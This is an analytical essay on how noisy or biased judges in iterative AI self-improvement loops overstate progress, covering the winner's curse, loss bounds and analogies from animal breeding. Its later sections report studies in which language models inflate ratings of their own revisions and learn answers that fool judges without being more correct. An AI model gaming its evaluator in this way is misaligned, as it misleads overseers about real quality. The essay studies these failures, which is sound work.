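Acharya and colleagues proved that pitting each winner against the next newcomer has no constant limit on its loss, even when the versions arrive in random order. In their construction, better versions are rarer. With 65,536 versions, for example, one has a value of 4δ, 15 have 3δ, 240 have 2δ, 3,840 have δ and the other 61,440 have 0. The judge prefers the worse of any two versions within δ of each other. The more common a value is, the later the last version with that value is likely to arrive. So after the best version has appeared,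 the incumbent will probably meet a version worth 3δ, then one worth 2δ, and so on down to 0. By their formula, this happens at least 75% of the time. But the loss grows very slowly, at a rate of log *n* / log log *n*, and 4δ is a modest loss after 65,535 comparisons.

### How much a climb can lose

A loop can do much worse than this because its candidates do not come from a fixed pool. Once the loop replaces the incumbent with a version that is worse by δ, the next candidates are edits of that worse version. Some of them will be slightly worse still, no matter how good the discarded version was.

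Suppose a judge compares texts on a 100-point quality scale and is always right when they differ by more than 0.1 point. Each acceptance can then lower the true value by up to 0.1 point, so after 1,000 acceptances the text could be 100 points worse than at the start (own calculation, as an illustration). In general, the limit on the loss is *T*δ, where *T* is the number of acceptances and δ is the largest difference the judge can get wrong. Rejected candidates don't lower the text's value, so long runs with few acceptances are safer than their length suggests. Karpathy's two-day run kept 20 changes out of about 700, so with this judge the limit would be 2 points. At that rate, 1,000 acceptances would take about 35,000 rounds.

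A judge that gives every version one fixed score behaves very differently. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of version *x* and *V*(*x*) its true value, and suppose that no score is wrong by more than δ. The loop accepts a candidate only if it scores above the incumbent, so the last version scores at least as high as the first. Therefore

*V*(last) ≥ *s*(last) − δ ≥ *s*(first) − δ ≥ *V*(first) − 2δ

and the run can lose at most 2δ, however many changes the loop accepts. With scores that are wrong by at most 0.1 point, the most it can lose is 0.2 points after 1,000 acceptances or after a million. The guarantee extends to good versions that the loop proposed along the way. The last version has the highest score of any that the judge saw, so the same two lines show that it is no more than 2δ worse than the best of them.

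The fixed scores protect the loop because they are consistent, not because they are more accurate. In this example, they can put two versions that are 0.15 points apart in the wrong order, while the pairwise judge can't. But if each version scores higher than the one before, the last must score higher than the first, so the verdicts can't form a cycle. The pairwise judge can approve 1,000 small steps down in quality, even though it would pick the first version over the last if it compared them directly.

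The 2δ limit fails if the judge redraws its errors. Suppose that the loop scores the incumbent afresh in every round, and each new score can be off by up to δ in either direction. Then one comparison can overrate the candidate by δ and underrate the incumbent by δ, so a single acceptance can lose 2δ, and the next can lose another 2δ. Scoring each version once and storing the result restores the limit, because even a score that contains random error is fixed once the loop has recorded it. Random errors often have no strict maximum, but the largest of 1,000 errors from a normal distribution is usually only a little over three times their standard deviation. The drawback is that a lucky score stays on the record too, and later candidates have to beat it. (A fixed set of test questions also gives each version a fixed score if the grading is repeatable, with errors that are persistent.)

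The limit also fails if the error grows, because it holds only when every score is within δ of the truth, including the scores of versions far from the starting version. A judge that rewards length can be perfectly consistent and still let a text get worse indefinitely, because each extra sentence adds to the error in the text's score.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

The *T*δ figure is an upper limit on the damage, and the actual loss will usually be smaller. To lose 100 points in 1,000 acceptances, the judge would have to err in the harmful direction every time, and the agent would have to keep supplying candidates that were worse by almost exactly 0.1 point. In most runs, some of the accepted changes are real improvements, and if the errors in close calls are random, some of them will favour the better version.

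But a judge can cause steady losses without being malicious. Acharya and colleagues' judge follows one rule that could be written down before it sees any version, and an ordinary bias can amount to much the same rule. Suppose a judge can't detect a quality difference of 0.05 points and prefers the longer text when two seem equally good. Each round, an agent adds a plausible but useless sentence that makes the text 0.05 points worse, and the judge accepts it. After 200 rounds the text is 10 points worse, and the same judge would now easily see that the original was better. Something like this could happen with GPT-4o-mini, which Xu and colleagues found to favor padding that sounds substantial.

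A judge that favors one position can have the same effect, regardless of the text's quality. If a loop always shows the candidate first, and the first position wins 15% of verdicts regardless of content, as it did on average with the *PRIMEAPE* judges, the loop will accept 150 candidates in 1,000 rounds because of their position alone. Most random edits to a good text make it slightly worse. If these 150 made it worse by 0.05 points on average, the text would lose 7.5 points (own calculation, with an invented average). That is half the theoretical limit of 15 points for 150 acceptances with a threshold of 0.1, but far more than the 0.2 points the text could lose under a judge of similar accuracy with fixed scores.

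## One round of selection: how much of the winner's lead is real

Many loops write several candidates in each round, score them and take the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, even if the judge has no bias, because a candidate is more likely to come first when its scoring error is positive. This is the *winner's curse*, which economists know from contract bidding, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to automatic searches for better prompts and programs. It defines the curse as the gap between the winner's score on the items used in the search and the same search procedure's average performance on fresh data.

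For a single round, we can calculate how large the gap should be.

### Splitting the lead in two

Suppose a round has *K* candidates whose true values have a standard deviation of *s*. The judge scores each one at its true value plus an independent error with a standard deviation of *e*. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²).

If both quantities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the highest of *K* scores is on average κ standard deviations above the round's average, where κ depends only on *K*. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. So

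measured lead = κ · √(*s*² + *e*²)

How much of this is real? Suppose first that *s* and *e* are equal. A candidate that scores 10 points above average may owe that to quality, to luck or to some of each. Since the two vary equally, the best guess is 5 points of each. In general, the real share of a lead is on average

*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

which is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true differences. The loop picks its winner by score alone, so the same share applies to the winner:

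real lead = *h*² · κ · √(*s*² + *e*²)

The rest of the lead is the winner's curse. If all the candidates are equally good, one still comes first, but *s* is zero and its whole lead is error.

For example, suppose four candidates have a true spread of 2 percentage points, and the error on a single test item has a variance of 0.1, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Averaging over *n* items divides that variance by *n*. With 16 items, *e* is 7.9 points and the winner leads by 8.4 points, of which 0.5 is real. With 256 items, *e* is 2.0 points and the winner leads by 2.9 points, of which 1.5 is real (own calculation). Sixteen times as much testing triples the real lead, but someone who saw only the scores would think the 16-item round went much better.

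Testing more candidates can be equally misleading. The next table compares four ways of using 256 item evaluations in one round, with the same spread and the same variance per item (own calculation).

| Candidates | Items for each | Measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 64 | 4.6 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 32 | 8.5 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 16 | 14.4 | 0.87 |

From four candidates to 16, the real lead hardly changes while the measured lead triples. Two loops that have made the same progress can therefore have very different logs. (The table treats writing a candidate as free. If it isn't, fewer candidates and more items look better.)

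Within a single round, it doesn't matter whether the judge's error is random or persistent, as long as it is independent across candidates. The distinction matters only for reducing *e*, because repeating a judgment shrinks only the random error.

### Where the formula comes from

Livestock breeders have used this result for a long time. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, cite J. L. Lush's *Animal Breeding Plans* of 1937 for what geneticists call the *breeder's equation*:

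*R* = *h*² · *S*

*S* is how far the animals chosen for breeding exceed the herd's average, and *R* is how far their offspring exceed it. *h*² is the heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 10 litres a day more than average and the heritability is 0.3, the daughters should give about 3 litres more. The other 7 litres came from things the daughters do not inherit, such as good pasture or a good year. In a loop, the winning score corresponds to the parents' yield, and the score on fresh items to the daughters'.

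James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in business decisions in 2006 and named it the *optimizer's curse*. Their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

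The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. When they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05, even though the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time. So an agent can pick the best option in nearly every round and still overestimate its progress.

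The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best one to pick, even though that estimate is too high. In the model above it always is, because every candidate's score shrinks by the same factor, which keeps them in the same order.

That stops being true when some scores are noisier than others, the case Smith and Winkler studied. Suppose candidate A scores 5 points above average on 16 items, and B scores 3 points above average on 256 items. With the spread and variance used earlier, A's lead over the average shrinks to 0.3 points and B's to 1.5, so B is the better choice (own calculation). A loop that tests some candidates on far fewer items than others should not compare their raw scores.

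Candidates with erratic scores have a similar advantage. In *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) modelled selection on noisy scores in an infinitely large population. Proportional selection, which gives each candidate offspring in proportion to its score, optimises the average score. Truncation selection, which keeps only the top scorers, optimises order statistics, such as the score that a candidate reaches in its best tenth of attempts. Under truncation selection, a program that occasionally scores very high can therefore displace one that is better on average.

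The third source is the theory of genetic algorithms, which improve a population of solutions by selection and recombination. In *tournament selection*, the algorithm draws a few members of the population at random and makes the best-scoring one a parent. Miller and Goldberg (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, worked out how strongly a tournament of a given size selects, first with exact scores and then with noisy ones. They tested their predictions on onemax, a toy problem where a solution is a string of bits and its quality is the number of ones. The predictions matched how fast the population converged for a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

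In this setting, noise slows progress but doesn't reverse it. With a perfect judge, the winner's real lead would be κ · *s*. Error multiplies that lead by *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²), which is the square root of *h*². When the judge's typical error is as large as the true spread, the winner's measured lead is twice its real lead, but selection still makes 71% of the progress it would make with a perfect judge. Even with the 16-item judge in the example, it makes about a quarter.

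In *Selection in the Presence of Noise*, Branke and Schmidt (2003) argue that noise isn't always harmful in evolutionary search. Designers of evolutionary algorithms often add randomness to selection on purpose, for instance by letting the weaker contestant win some tournaments, and noisy scores have much the same effect.

The winner's lead is its margin over the average candidate. In a genetic algorithm, the average candidate is roughly as good as the current population, so any real lead is progress. A keep-if-better loop starts each round from an incumbent, and the average candidate may be much worse than that incumbent, so even a real lead may not be progress.

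### An error that all candidates share

Hu and Tang adapted the one-round model to loops with an incumbent. Their loop measures each candidate's gain by subtracting the incumbent's score from the candidate's on the same questions, which cancels out difficulty shared by every version. But if the incumbent happened to do badly on these questions, every candidate in the round looks better than it is, and if the incumbent was lucky, every candidate looks worse.

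Hu and Tang therefore divide the error into a part that all the round's candidates share and a part specific to each. The shared part can't affect which candidate comes first or how large its lead is, so only the specific part belongs in the formula for the lead. But the shared part does affect whether the winner appears to beat the incumbent.

In their experiments, the specific part made up between 44% and 60% of the error variance. If we split the variance equally in the 16-item example, the winner leads the average candidate by 6.1 points instead of 8.4, and 0.7 points of that lead are real. The other half of the variance becomes an error shared by all four candidates, typically 5.6 points up or down (own calculation). All four may therefore seem to beat the incumbent by 5 points because of this shared error alone, so their agreement is poor evidence that the changes work.

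When each round uses fresh items, the shared error raises some winners' scores and lowers others, averaging zero over many rounds, so the formula for the average overstatement needs no further correction. But this average covers all winners, including those the loop later rejects.

### Counting only what the loop accepts

The keep-if-better rule then accepts only the winners that score higher than the incumbent, which selects for luck a second time. The effect is easiest to see with one candidate per round, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, because a lone candidate's score is right on average before the rule is applied. Suppose the candidate is actually worse than the incumbent by *e*, one standard deviation of the error. The loop accepts it only if the error is larger than +*e*, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages about 1.53*e*, as Hu and Tang calculate, so the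 change looks like an improvement of about 0.53*e*.

With the 7.9-point error from the 16-item example, when the loop accepts a change that makes the agent 7.9 points worse, it would record a gain of 4.2 points on average (own calculation). Every accepted change would appear in the log as a gain, because the loop accepts only changes with positive scores.

The worse the typical candidate is, the more luck it needs to pass the acceptance filter, and the more its score overstates its effect. So the filter adds most to the winner's curse when most proposals are harmful.

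Hu and Tang compared the model with 72 changes that loops accepted in their first round, when no earlier decision had used the test items. They estimated the candidates' likely quality from separate pilot runs.

| Test items | Overstatement in the loops | Model, accepted winners only | Model, all winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

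With 16 items, a prediction that ignored the acceptance filter would have missed a third of the overstatement. The close match in that row is partly luck, because it averages over four combinations of model and task, and the predictions for some of them were far off. On one task the prediction was 5.9 points and the loops overstated by 1.9, while on another the prediction was 7.0 and they overstated by 12.9. Each of those figures comes from only four to six accepted changes. The predictions are a fair guide to the typical size of the curse but unreliable for any one loop.

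### How good the proposals are

The spread of the candidates and their average quality have to come from experiments, because a normal loop produces only noisy scores. Hu and Tang therefore made what they call oracle runs, in which they scored every candidate, including the rejected ones, on 600 held-out items that never influenced what the loop kept.

In these runs, a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked on one of three tasks: sorting questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77), or solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The loop was meant to improve the instruction that the model received with every item, starting from one sentence such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model was given the current instruction and four of its own mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. Each combination of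 model and task yielded between 55 and 152 candidate instructions.

The first rewrite was often a big improvement. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round candidates beat the original sentence, depending on the model. Most later rewrites did harm. Only 4% to 39% of them beat the version they were meant to replace, and their average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points.

These models have only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a frontier model would probably write better instructions. But a better writer didn't help much within this range. When the 14-billion-parameter model wrote instructions for the smallest one, only 9% of its later rewrites helped on TREC and 20% on each of the other two tasks. Karpathy's much stronger agent, working on training code, had about 97% of its changes rejected, although many may have been neutral rather than harmful.

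When proposals are this bad, even a real lead may be useless. For the smallest model on TREC, later rewrites lowered the score by 13.5 points on average, with a spread of 7.1. A perfect judge choosing the best of four would find one about 7.3 points better than average, which is still about 6 points worse than the incumbent (own calculation, assuming a normal distribution). In most rounds, the right decision is to reject all four. Ranking the candidates accurately matters less here than comparing them accurately with the incumbent, which is the comparison the shared error affects.

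Hu and Tang also used the 600 held-out items to measure how much of the winner's lead was real. They split the items at random into two parts, one standing in for the loop's test and the other for the truth. In every round, they picked the candidate that did best on the first part and compared its lead over the other candidates on both parts. They repeated this with 200 random splits for each of nine combinations of model, task and software.

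With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real. The range is so wide because the spread of the candidates varied so much. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the later rewrites in a round typically differed by only 0.6 points on Banking77 but by 7.1 points on TREC. If the error specific to each candidate has a variance of 0.05 per item, the formula gives a real share of about 1% on Banking77 and 62% on TREC (own calculation).

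Across the nine combinations and tests of 8 to 256 items, the formula's estimate of the real share was off by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate tended to be too high when a few rewrites were disastrous. Such rewrites widen the spread, but any judge can reject them, and the remaining candidates are closer together than the spread suggests. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects, the average error fell to 0.034.

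A loop can estimate its real share from its item-by-item results, without held-out items. Disagreements between candidates on individual items show how large the error is, and any spread in the scores that the error doesn't explain must be real. When Hu and Tang multiplied the winners' leads by this estimate, the average lead with 16 items came within 0.6 points of the held-out figure, compared with 5.0 points before the correction. Estimates from single runs are rough, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so a real share of 0.3 might easily be estimated as 0.15 or 0.45. The correction doesn't account for the shared error, which moves all the candidates' scores together.

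### A search whose finalists moved in opposite directions

The winner's curse predicts a drop on fresh data, but other things can also cause one. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for extra rewards that would help a learning agent solve small grid puzzles, such as finding a key and opening a door. The rewards were for simple events like picking up an object. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that gradually concentrates on the region where candidates have scored well. The other drew its candidates at random.

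Each search scored 120 candidates on two tasks, with three random seeds per task. The score is the agent's average success rate during training, from 0 to 1. Metoyer then retrained the top three from each search on ten new seeds per task.

| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
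| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all three random-search finalists rose, which reversed the order of the two groups. The falls look like a winner's curse, but the random-search finalists also had the top three of 120 noisy scores, so their scores should have fallen too. The effect might be milder for random search, because its candidates don't cluster around earlier winners and so probably differ more in quality. That could explain why their scores fell less, but it doesn't explain why they rose.

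Metoyer's competing explanation is that the two groups of finalists were retrained on different sets of fresh seeds. If one set was hard and the other easy, that alone could produce the whole pattern. All finalists in a group would then share the same error, which is the kind of shared error Hu and Tang describe. Differences between the processors that ran the training also added some noise. Metoyer tested neither explanation.

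In a later stage of the study, Metoyer took the finalist from each search that had done best on the fresh seeds and trained both on the same 20 new seeds per task. Averaged over the two tasks, the CMA-ES finalist scored 0.593 and the random-search finalist 0.581 (own calculation from the published averages). The CMA-ES finalist had scored 0.692 in the search, so its fall persisted on a second set of seeds and looks like a real winner's curse. The random-search finalist had risen from 0.610 in the search to 0.632 on the first fresh seeds, but now scored slightly below its search score, so the rise looks like luck. The 0.632 was also the highest of three noisy scores, so it was probably too high for the same reason as the scores in the original search.

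## How errors add up over many rounds

Each round starts from the version the previous round kept, so the effects of wrong verdicts add up over a run. Their speed depends on how the average proposal changes the true value and on whether the judge's errors favour some feature. For now, we assume that the loop tests on fresh items in every round, so a version that won by luck doesn't carry that luck into the next round.

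### Random errors and neutral proposals

Suppose each of an agent's changes is equally likely to raise or lower the true value by 0.1 point, and the judge's verdicts are pure chance. The true value then follows a *random walk*, a series of steps in random directions. Many steps cancel out, but because the variances of independent steps add, the typical distance from the start after *T* accepted changes is 0.1 · √*T* points. This distance is 1 point after 100 changes, about 3 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000 (own calculation). By comparison, the worst case for 1,000 such changes was a loss of 100 points.

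A random walk has no tendency to return to its starting point, so a single run can end well above or below it. Gains and losses cancel out over many runs, so the average change is zero.

If proposals are neutral on average, the work improves steadily as long as the judge's verdicts contain any information. Suppose each round has four candidates, their true effects have a spread of 1, and the judging noise is 2. The one-round formula gives the winner a real lead of 0.46 over the average proposal. Since the average proposal has no effect, the work improves by an average of 0.46 per round. After 100 rounds its true value has risen by about 46, give or take 10 for the random walk (own calculation).

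### Random errors and harmful proposals

Once a version is reasonably good, most proposals make it worse, as the oracle runs showed. Hu and Tang work out what happens in the extreme case, where all proposals are equally harmful. Their Proposition 3 assumes that every candidate changes the true value by the same negative amount μ, that the loop draws fresh test items in each round, and that the distributions of proposals and errors never change. The loop then accepts a candidate with probability

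*p* = Pr[ *c* + *e* · max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ) > |μ| ]

where *c* is the error that all the round's candidates share, *e* is the typical size of the error specific to each, and the *Z*s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each candidate. On average the true value falls by |μ| · *p* per round, or |μ| · *p* · *T* over *T* rounds. Yet every accepted change reports a gain.

The proof is short. All the candidates are equally bad, so the judge has nothing to find, and every acceptance costs |μ|.

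The next table shows the loss per round (own calculation) when every proposal makes the work 1 point worse. As before, the error variance is 0.1 per test item, and candidates in the same round share half of it.

| Test items per round | Loss with one candidate | Loss with four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.45 points | 0.76 points |
| 256 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

More test items reduce the loss, but slowly, because a 1-point harm is hard to detect. Adding candidates increases the loss. It gives the judge better options when some candidates are better than others, but here it only raises the chance that one scores well by luck.

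With one candidate and 16 items, 100 rounds would lower the true score by 45 points, while the log would show a gain of about 6 points for each of the roughly 45 accepted changes. Those gains add up to about 270 percentage points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale and should alert anyone reading the log. The incumbent's score in the next round would also show the decline, because it comes from items that were not used to accept the change.

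The loss can't continue at this rate forever. Hu and Tang call the result local, meaning it holds only while the proposals keep the same average effect. Once an agent has ruined a prompt, that prompt will be easier to improve, just as the crude one-sentence prompts were in the first round.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the judge has a chance to pick better ones. In pilot runs with the smallest model on Banking77, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on average, with a spread of 5.1. With four candidates and 16 fresh items per round, the mathematical model predicts a loss of only about 0.1 points per round, even though the loop would accept a change in two rounds out of three. With 256 items, it predicts a gain of 1.5 points (own calculation). This loop is close to the boundary between gain and loss, and the number of test items determines whether accuracy rises or falls.

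Complete runs have not clearly shown the predicted decline. In Hu and Tang's exploratory experiments, loops with 16 items lost accuracy on Banking77, but there were only three such loops. When the researchers repeated the experiment with eight new seeds and a plan fixed in advance, the loops ended 0.6 points below the starting prompt (standard error 0.7), and four of the eight lost accuracy. Their scores on the test items meanwhile rose by 12.5 points.

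Those loops reused the same 16 items in every round, as most loops do, so Proposition 3 doesn't strictly apply to them. If the current version scored well partly by luck, a new version still has to beat that old score. This may make a loop accept fewer harmful changes, but it can also make it reject good ones.

### A judge that favours a feature

Systematic bias can push a loop in one direction even when the proposals are neutral. Biologists study the same problem when selection for one trait changes another, and analyse it with the *Price equation*. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes between parent and offspring. The part due to selection is the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, and *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) shows how this leads to the breeder's equation.

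In each round of a loop, the winner of *K* candidates leaves *K* copies and the losers leave none, so the average is one copy per candidate. Suppose there are two candidates, which add 30 words and 10 words, and the first wins. The average of copies times words added is (2 · 30 + 0 · 10) / 2 = 30. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 · 20, gives a covariance of 10 words between copies and words added, which is how far the winner exceeds the round's average. This covariance equals the winner's difference from the average for any feature and any number of candidates.

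Selection depends only on the judged change, so it can affect a feature only through the feature's covariance with the judged change. Suppose a feature *z* changes linearly, on average, with the judged change *J*. A candidate whose *J* is one unit above the mean then has, on average, Cov(*z*, *J*) / Var(*J*) more of the feature. The winner's *J* is κ · SD(*J*) above the mean, where κ is defined as in the one-round model and SD is the standard deviation. The winner therefore has, on average, κ · Cov(*z*, *J*) / SD(*J*) more of the feature than the average candidate.

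We can now let *z* be the true change. Adding the average effect of a proposal, μ, which selection among the candidates cannot alter, gives

winner's expected true change = μ + κ · Cov(true change, judged change) / SD(judged change)

For a judge without bias, the covariance equals the variance of the true changes, and the second term is the real lead from the one-round model. A judge that overrates every version by the same amount is equally harmless because, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. Errors do damage when they vary with what the candidates do.

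Wahi also describes a rewritten prompt that raised the share of explanations a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The gain came from using the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

### A worked example

Suppose that every candidate changes both the quality of a text's argument and the amount of padding. The two changes are independent, each averages zero, and each has a spread of 1. The judge adds 0.1 points for each unit of padding, which really costs 0.2 points. The judging noise is 2, and there are four candidates in each round. Then (own calculation)

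SD(judged change) = √(1² + 0.1² + 2²) = 2.24

padding added per round = 1.03 · 0.1 / 2.24 = 0.046

true gain per round = 1.03 · (1 − 0.2 · 0.1) / 2.24 = 0.45

(These figures assume that the loop always takes the best of the four. A keep-if-better rule would reject all four in about one round in 16, which changes the results by less than 2%.)

The padding also follows a random walk, because the winner's padding varies by about one unit each round for reasons unrelated to the bias. The random walk is larger at first, but the steady growth overtakes it after about 470 rounds.

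| Rounds | Padding from the bias | Typical random displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 470 | 22 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 460 | 100 |

After 100 rounds, about a third of runs would have less padding than they started with, so a short trial could easily miss the bias. After 10,000 rounds, hardly any runs would have less padding than they started with.

Padding does little harm while the agent can still make large improvements. In the early rounds, better arguments add 0.46 points per round and padding takes away less than 0.01. But if the agent runs out of large improvements and the spread of its quality changes shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the true value falls by 0.005 points per round, even though the judge's bias has not changed.

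The sign of the covariance determines whether the loop makes progress. When the average proposal is neutral, the true value rises only if

(spread of quality changes)² > reward · cost · (spread of padding changes)²

where the reward is what the judge adds for a unit of padding and the cost is what the padding really takes away. In the example the right-hand side is 0.02, so the loop starts to do harm when the spread of quality changes falls below about 0.14. No property of the judge on its own can tell us whether a loop is safe, because the condition also depends on what the agent proposes.

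The judging noise does not appear in the condition. It affects only the speed of change, so averaging more verdicts speeds up whichever is happening, improvement or decline. Averaging 16 verdicts in each late round, for example, would reduce the noise from 2 to 0.5, and the true value would fall by 0.020 points per round instead of 0.005.

The late losses are small compared with the early gains. At the original noise level, it takes nearly 90 late rounds to undo the progress of one early round. The danger comes from leaving a finished loop running for thousands of rounds.

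Padding can also grow under a judge that gives it no credit, if better arguments tend to be longer. With a correlation of 0.3 between changes in argument quality and changes in length, padding grows by 0.14 units per round, three times as fast as it did because of the bias (own calculation). Biologists call this a *correlated response*, and Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold worked out how to separate it from direct selection. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, applies their method to split the change in each trait into a direct part, from selection on that trait, and an indirect part, from selection on the traits that vary with it.

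So a text that gets longer over a run doesn't prove that its judge rewards length. To separate the effects of length and quality on the verdicts, one can estimate both together with multiple regression, as Lande and Arnold did for traits in plants and animals. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* warns that the results depend heavily on which traits the regression includes. Applying the method to a loop is harder because it also requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

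### Three assumptions behind the straight line

The steady growth in the example assumes that the supply of changes stays the same, that padding has no limit, and that the judge's bias is constant. None of these is likely to hold for a whole run.

The supply of good changes usually shrinks first. When Hu and Tang repeated their loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first round produced between 90% and 112% of the final gain, and only 7% of later rewrites helped on one task and 20% on the other. When they then started the loop from a prompt that was already good, 45% of the rewrites on Banking77 still helped, but only 5% helped by more than 2 points. Useless sentences are much easier to supply, so the balance in the example tends to shift toward them as a run goes on.

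If the agent also starts padding more often because padded versions survive, the average proposal will add padding even before selection. That growth comes on top of the 0.046 units per round.

Limits on the feature work the other way. Hu and Tang's loop told its model to keep every instruction under 120 words and refused any that exceeded 180, which caps whatever a preference for length can do. (Features also tend to limit themselves, for instance when a text has so much padding that most edits remove some.)

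The assumption about the judge's bias is the one most likely to fail in a harmful way, because a long search can reach versions unlike any used to test the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi describes a loop that rewrote the instructions of a judge of code quality to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the software couldn't read, and the software silently recorded a rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. Since human ratings averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the rewrite, which no earlier measurement of bias would have predicted.

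A more technical assumption is that a feature rises linearly with the judged change. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* notes that the standard equations for several traits rely on a normal distribution. In a loop, a few disastrous rewrites per round are enough to make the distribution non-normal. The covariance calculation with 30 and 10 words is still exact then, but the step that brings in κ is only approximate.

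### Bias growth when a model revises its own work

In 2024, two groups measured how a judge's errors grow when the same language model writes and judges. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues had six models revise their own answers up to ten times, accepting a revision only if the model itself rated it higher. One task was translation, rated from −25 to 0. For three of the models, a graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba before and after the ten rounds. The table shows how far the models' ratings exceeded the student's on average.

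| Model | Excess at the start | Excess after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human ratings showed no measurable improvement in any of the three. GPT-3.5's excess grew least, but it started close to the maximum of 25. In one example, GPT-4 and the human rater both gave a faulty translation −11. After two revisions, the human rating was still −11, but GPT-4 gave its own work a perfect 0.

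Part of this growth is probably the winner's curse and not a growing bias, because the models accepted only revisions that they rated higher.

In a second task, the models had to write a text that used about 30 given concepts, and a program checked whether any were missing. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from about 2% to 20% in the first five rounds, then levelled off. Its own estimate kept rising, so the gap between the two widened sharply.

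*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found similar behaviour in essays. The researchers had GPT-3.5 both revise and judge 23 college application essays for five rounds, with no rule for rejecting a bad revision. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, and the human scores fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge was still too generous, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

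In this experiment, much of the growing bias came from the history that the author and judge shared. When Pan and colleagues showed the same essays to another copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Starting the judge afresh in every round avoids this shared history.

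These models are now old, and five or ten rounds are too few to distinguish linear growth from other kinds. More recent experiments are longer or use newer models, but they train a model on a judge's verdicts instead of editing a text. The selection is similar because the model learns to produce more of what the judge accepts.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of school maths answers. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, two rounds of training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. By the end, the judge could also barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. It accepted correct answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 31 points at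 the start.

Much of the change came from the answers rather than the judge. Zhou kept a copy of the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after a round of training. On a smaller sample, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The later answers also fooled judges from other companies more often, so the effect was not limited to a copy of the model that wrote them.

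When Zhou continued the training for five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy had little room to grow, because it can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment that limit was 79 points, and the gap reached 74. When the model could write out its reasoning and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 9 points.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked the growth more closely, over 150 to 250 training steps. Wang trained two small models on maths using judges that never changed, in 12 combinations of model and judge. In every combination, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose and then levelled off. For the smaller model, it rose from 45% to 99% with a weak 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and much more slowly, from 16% to 47%, with a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family.

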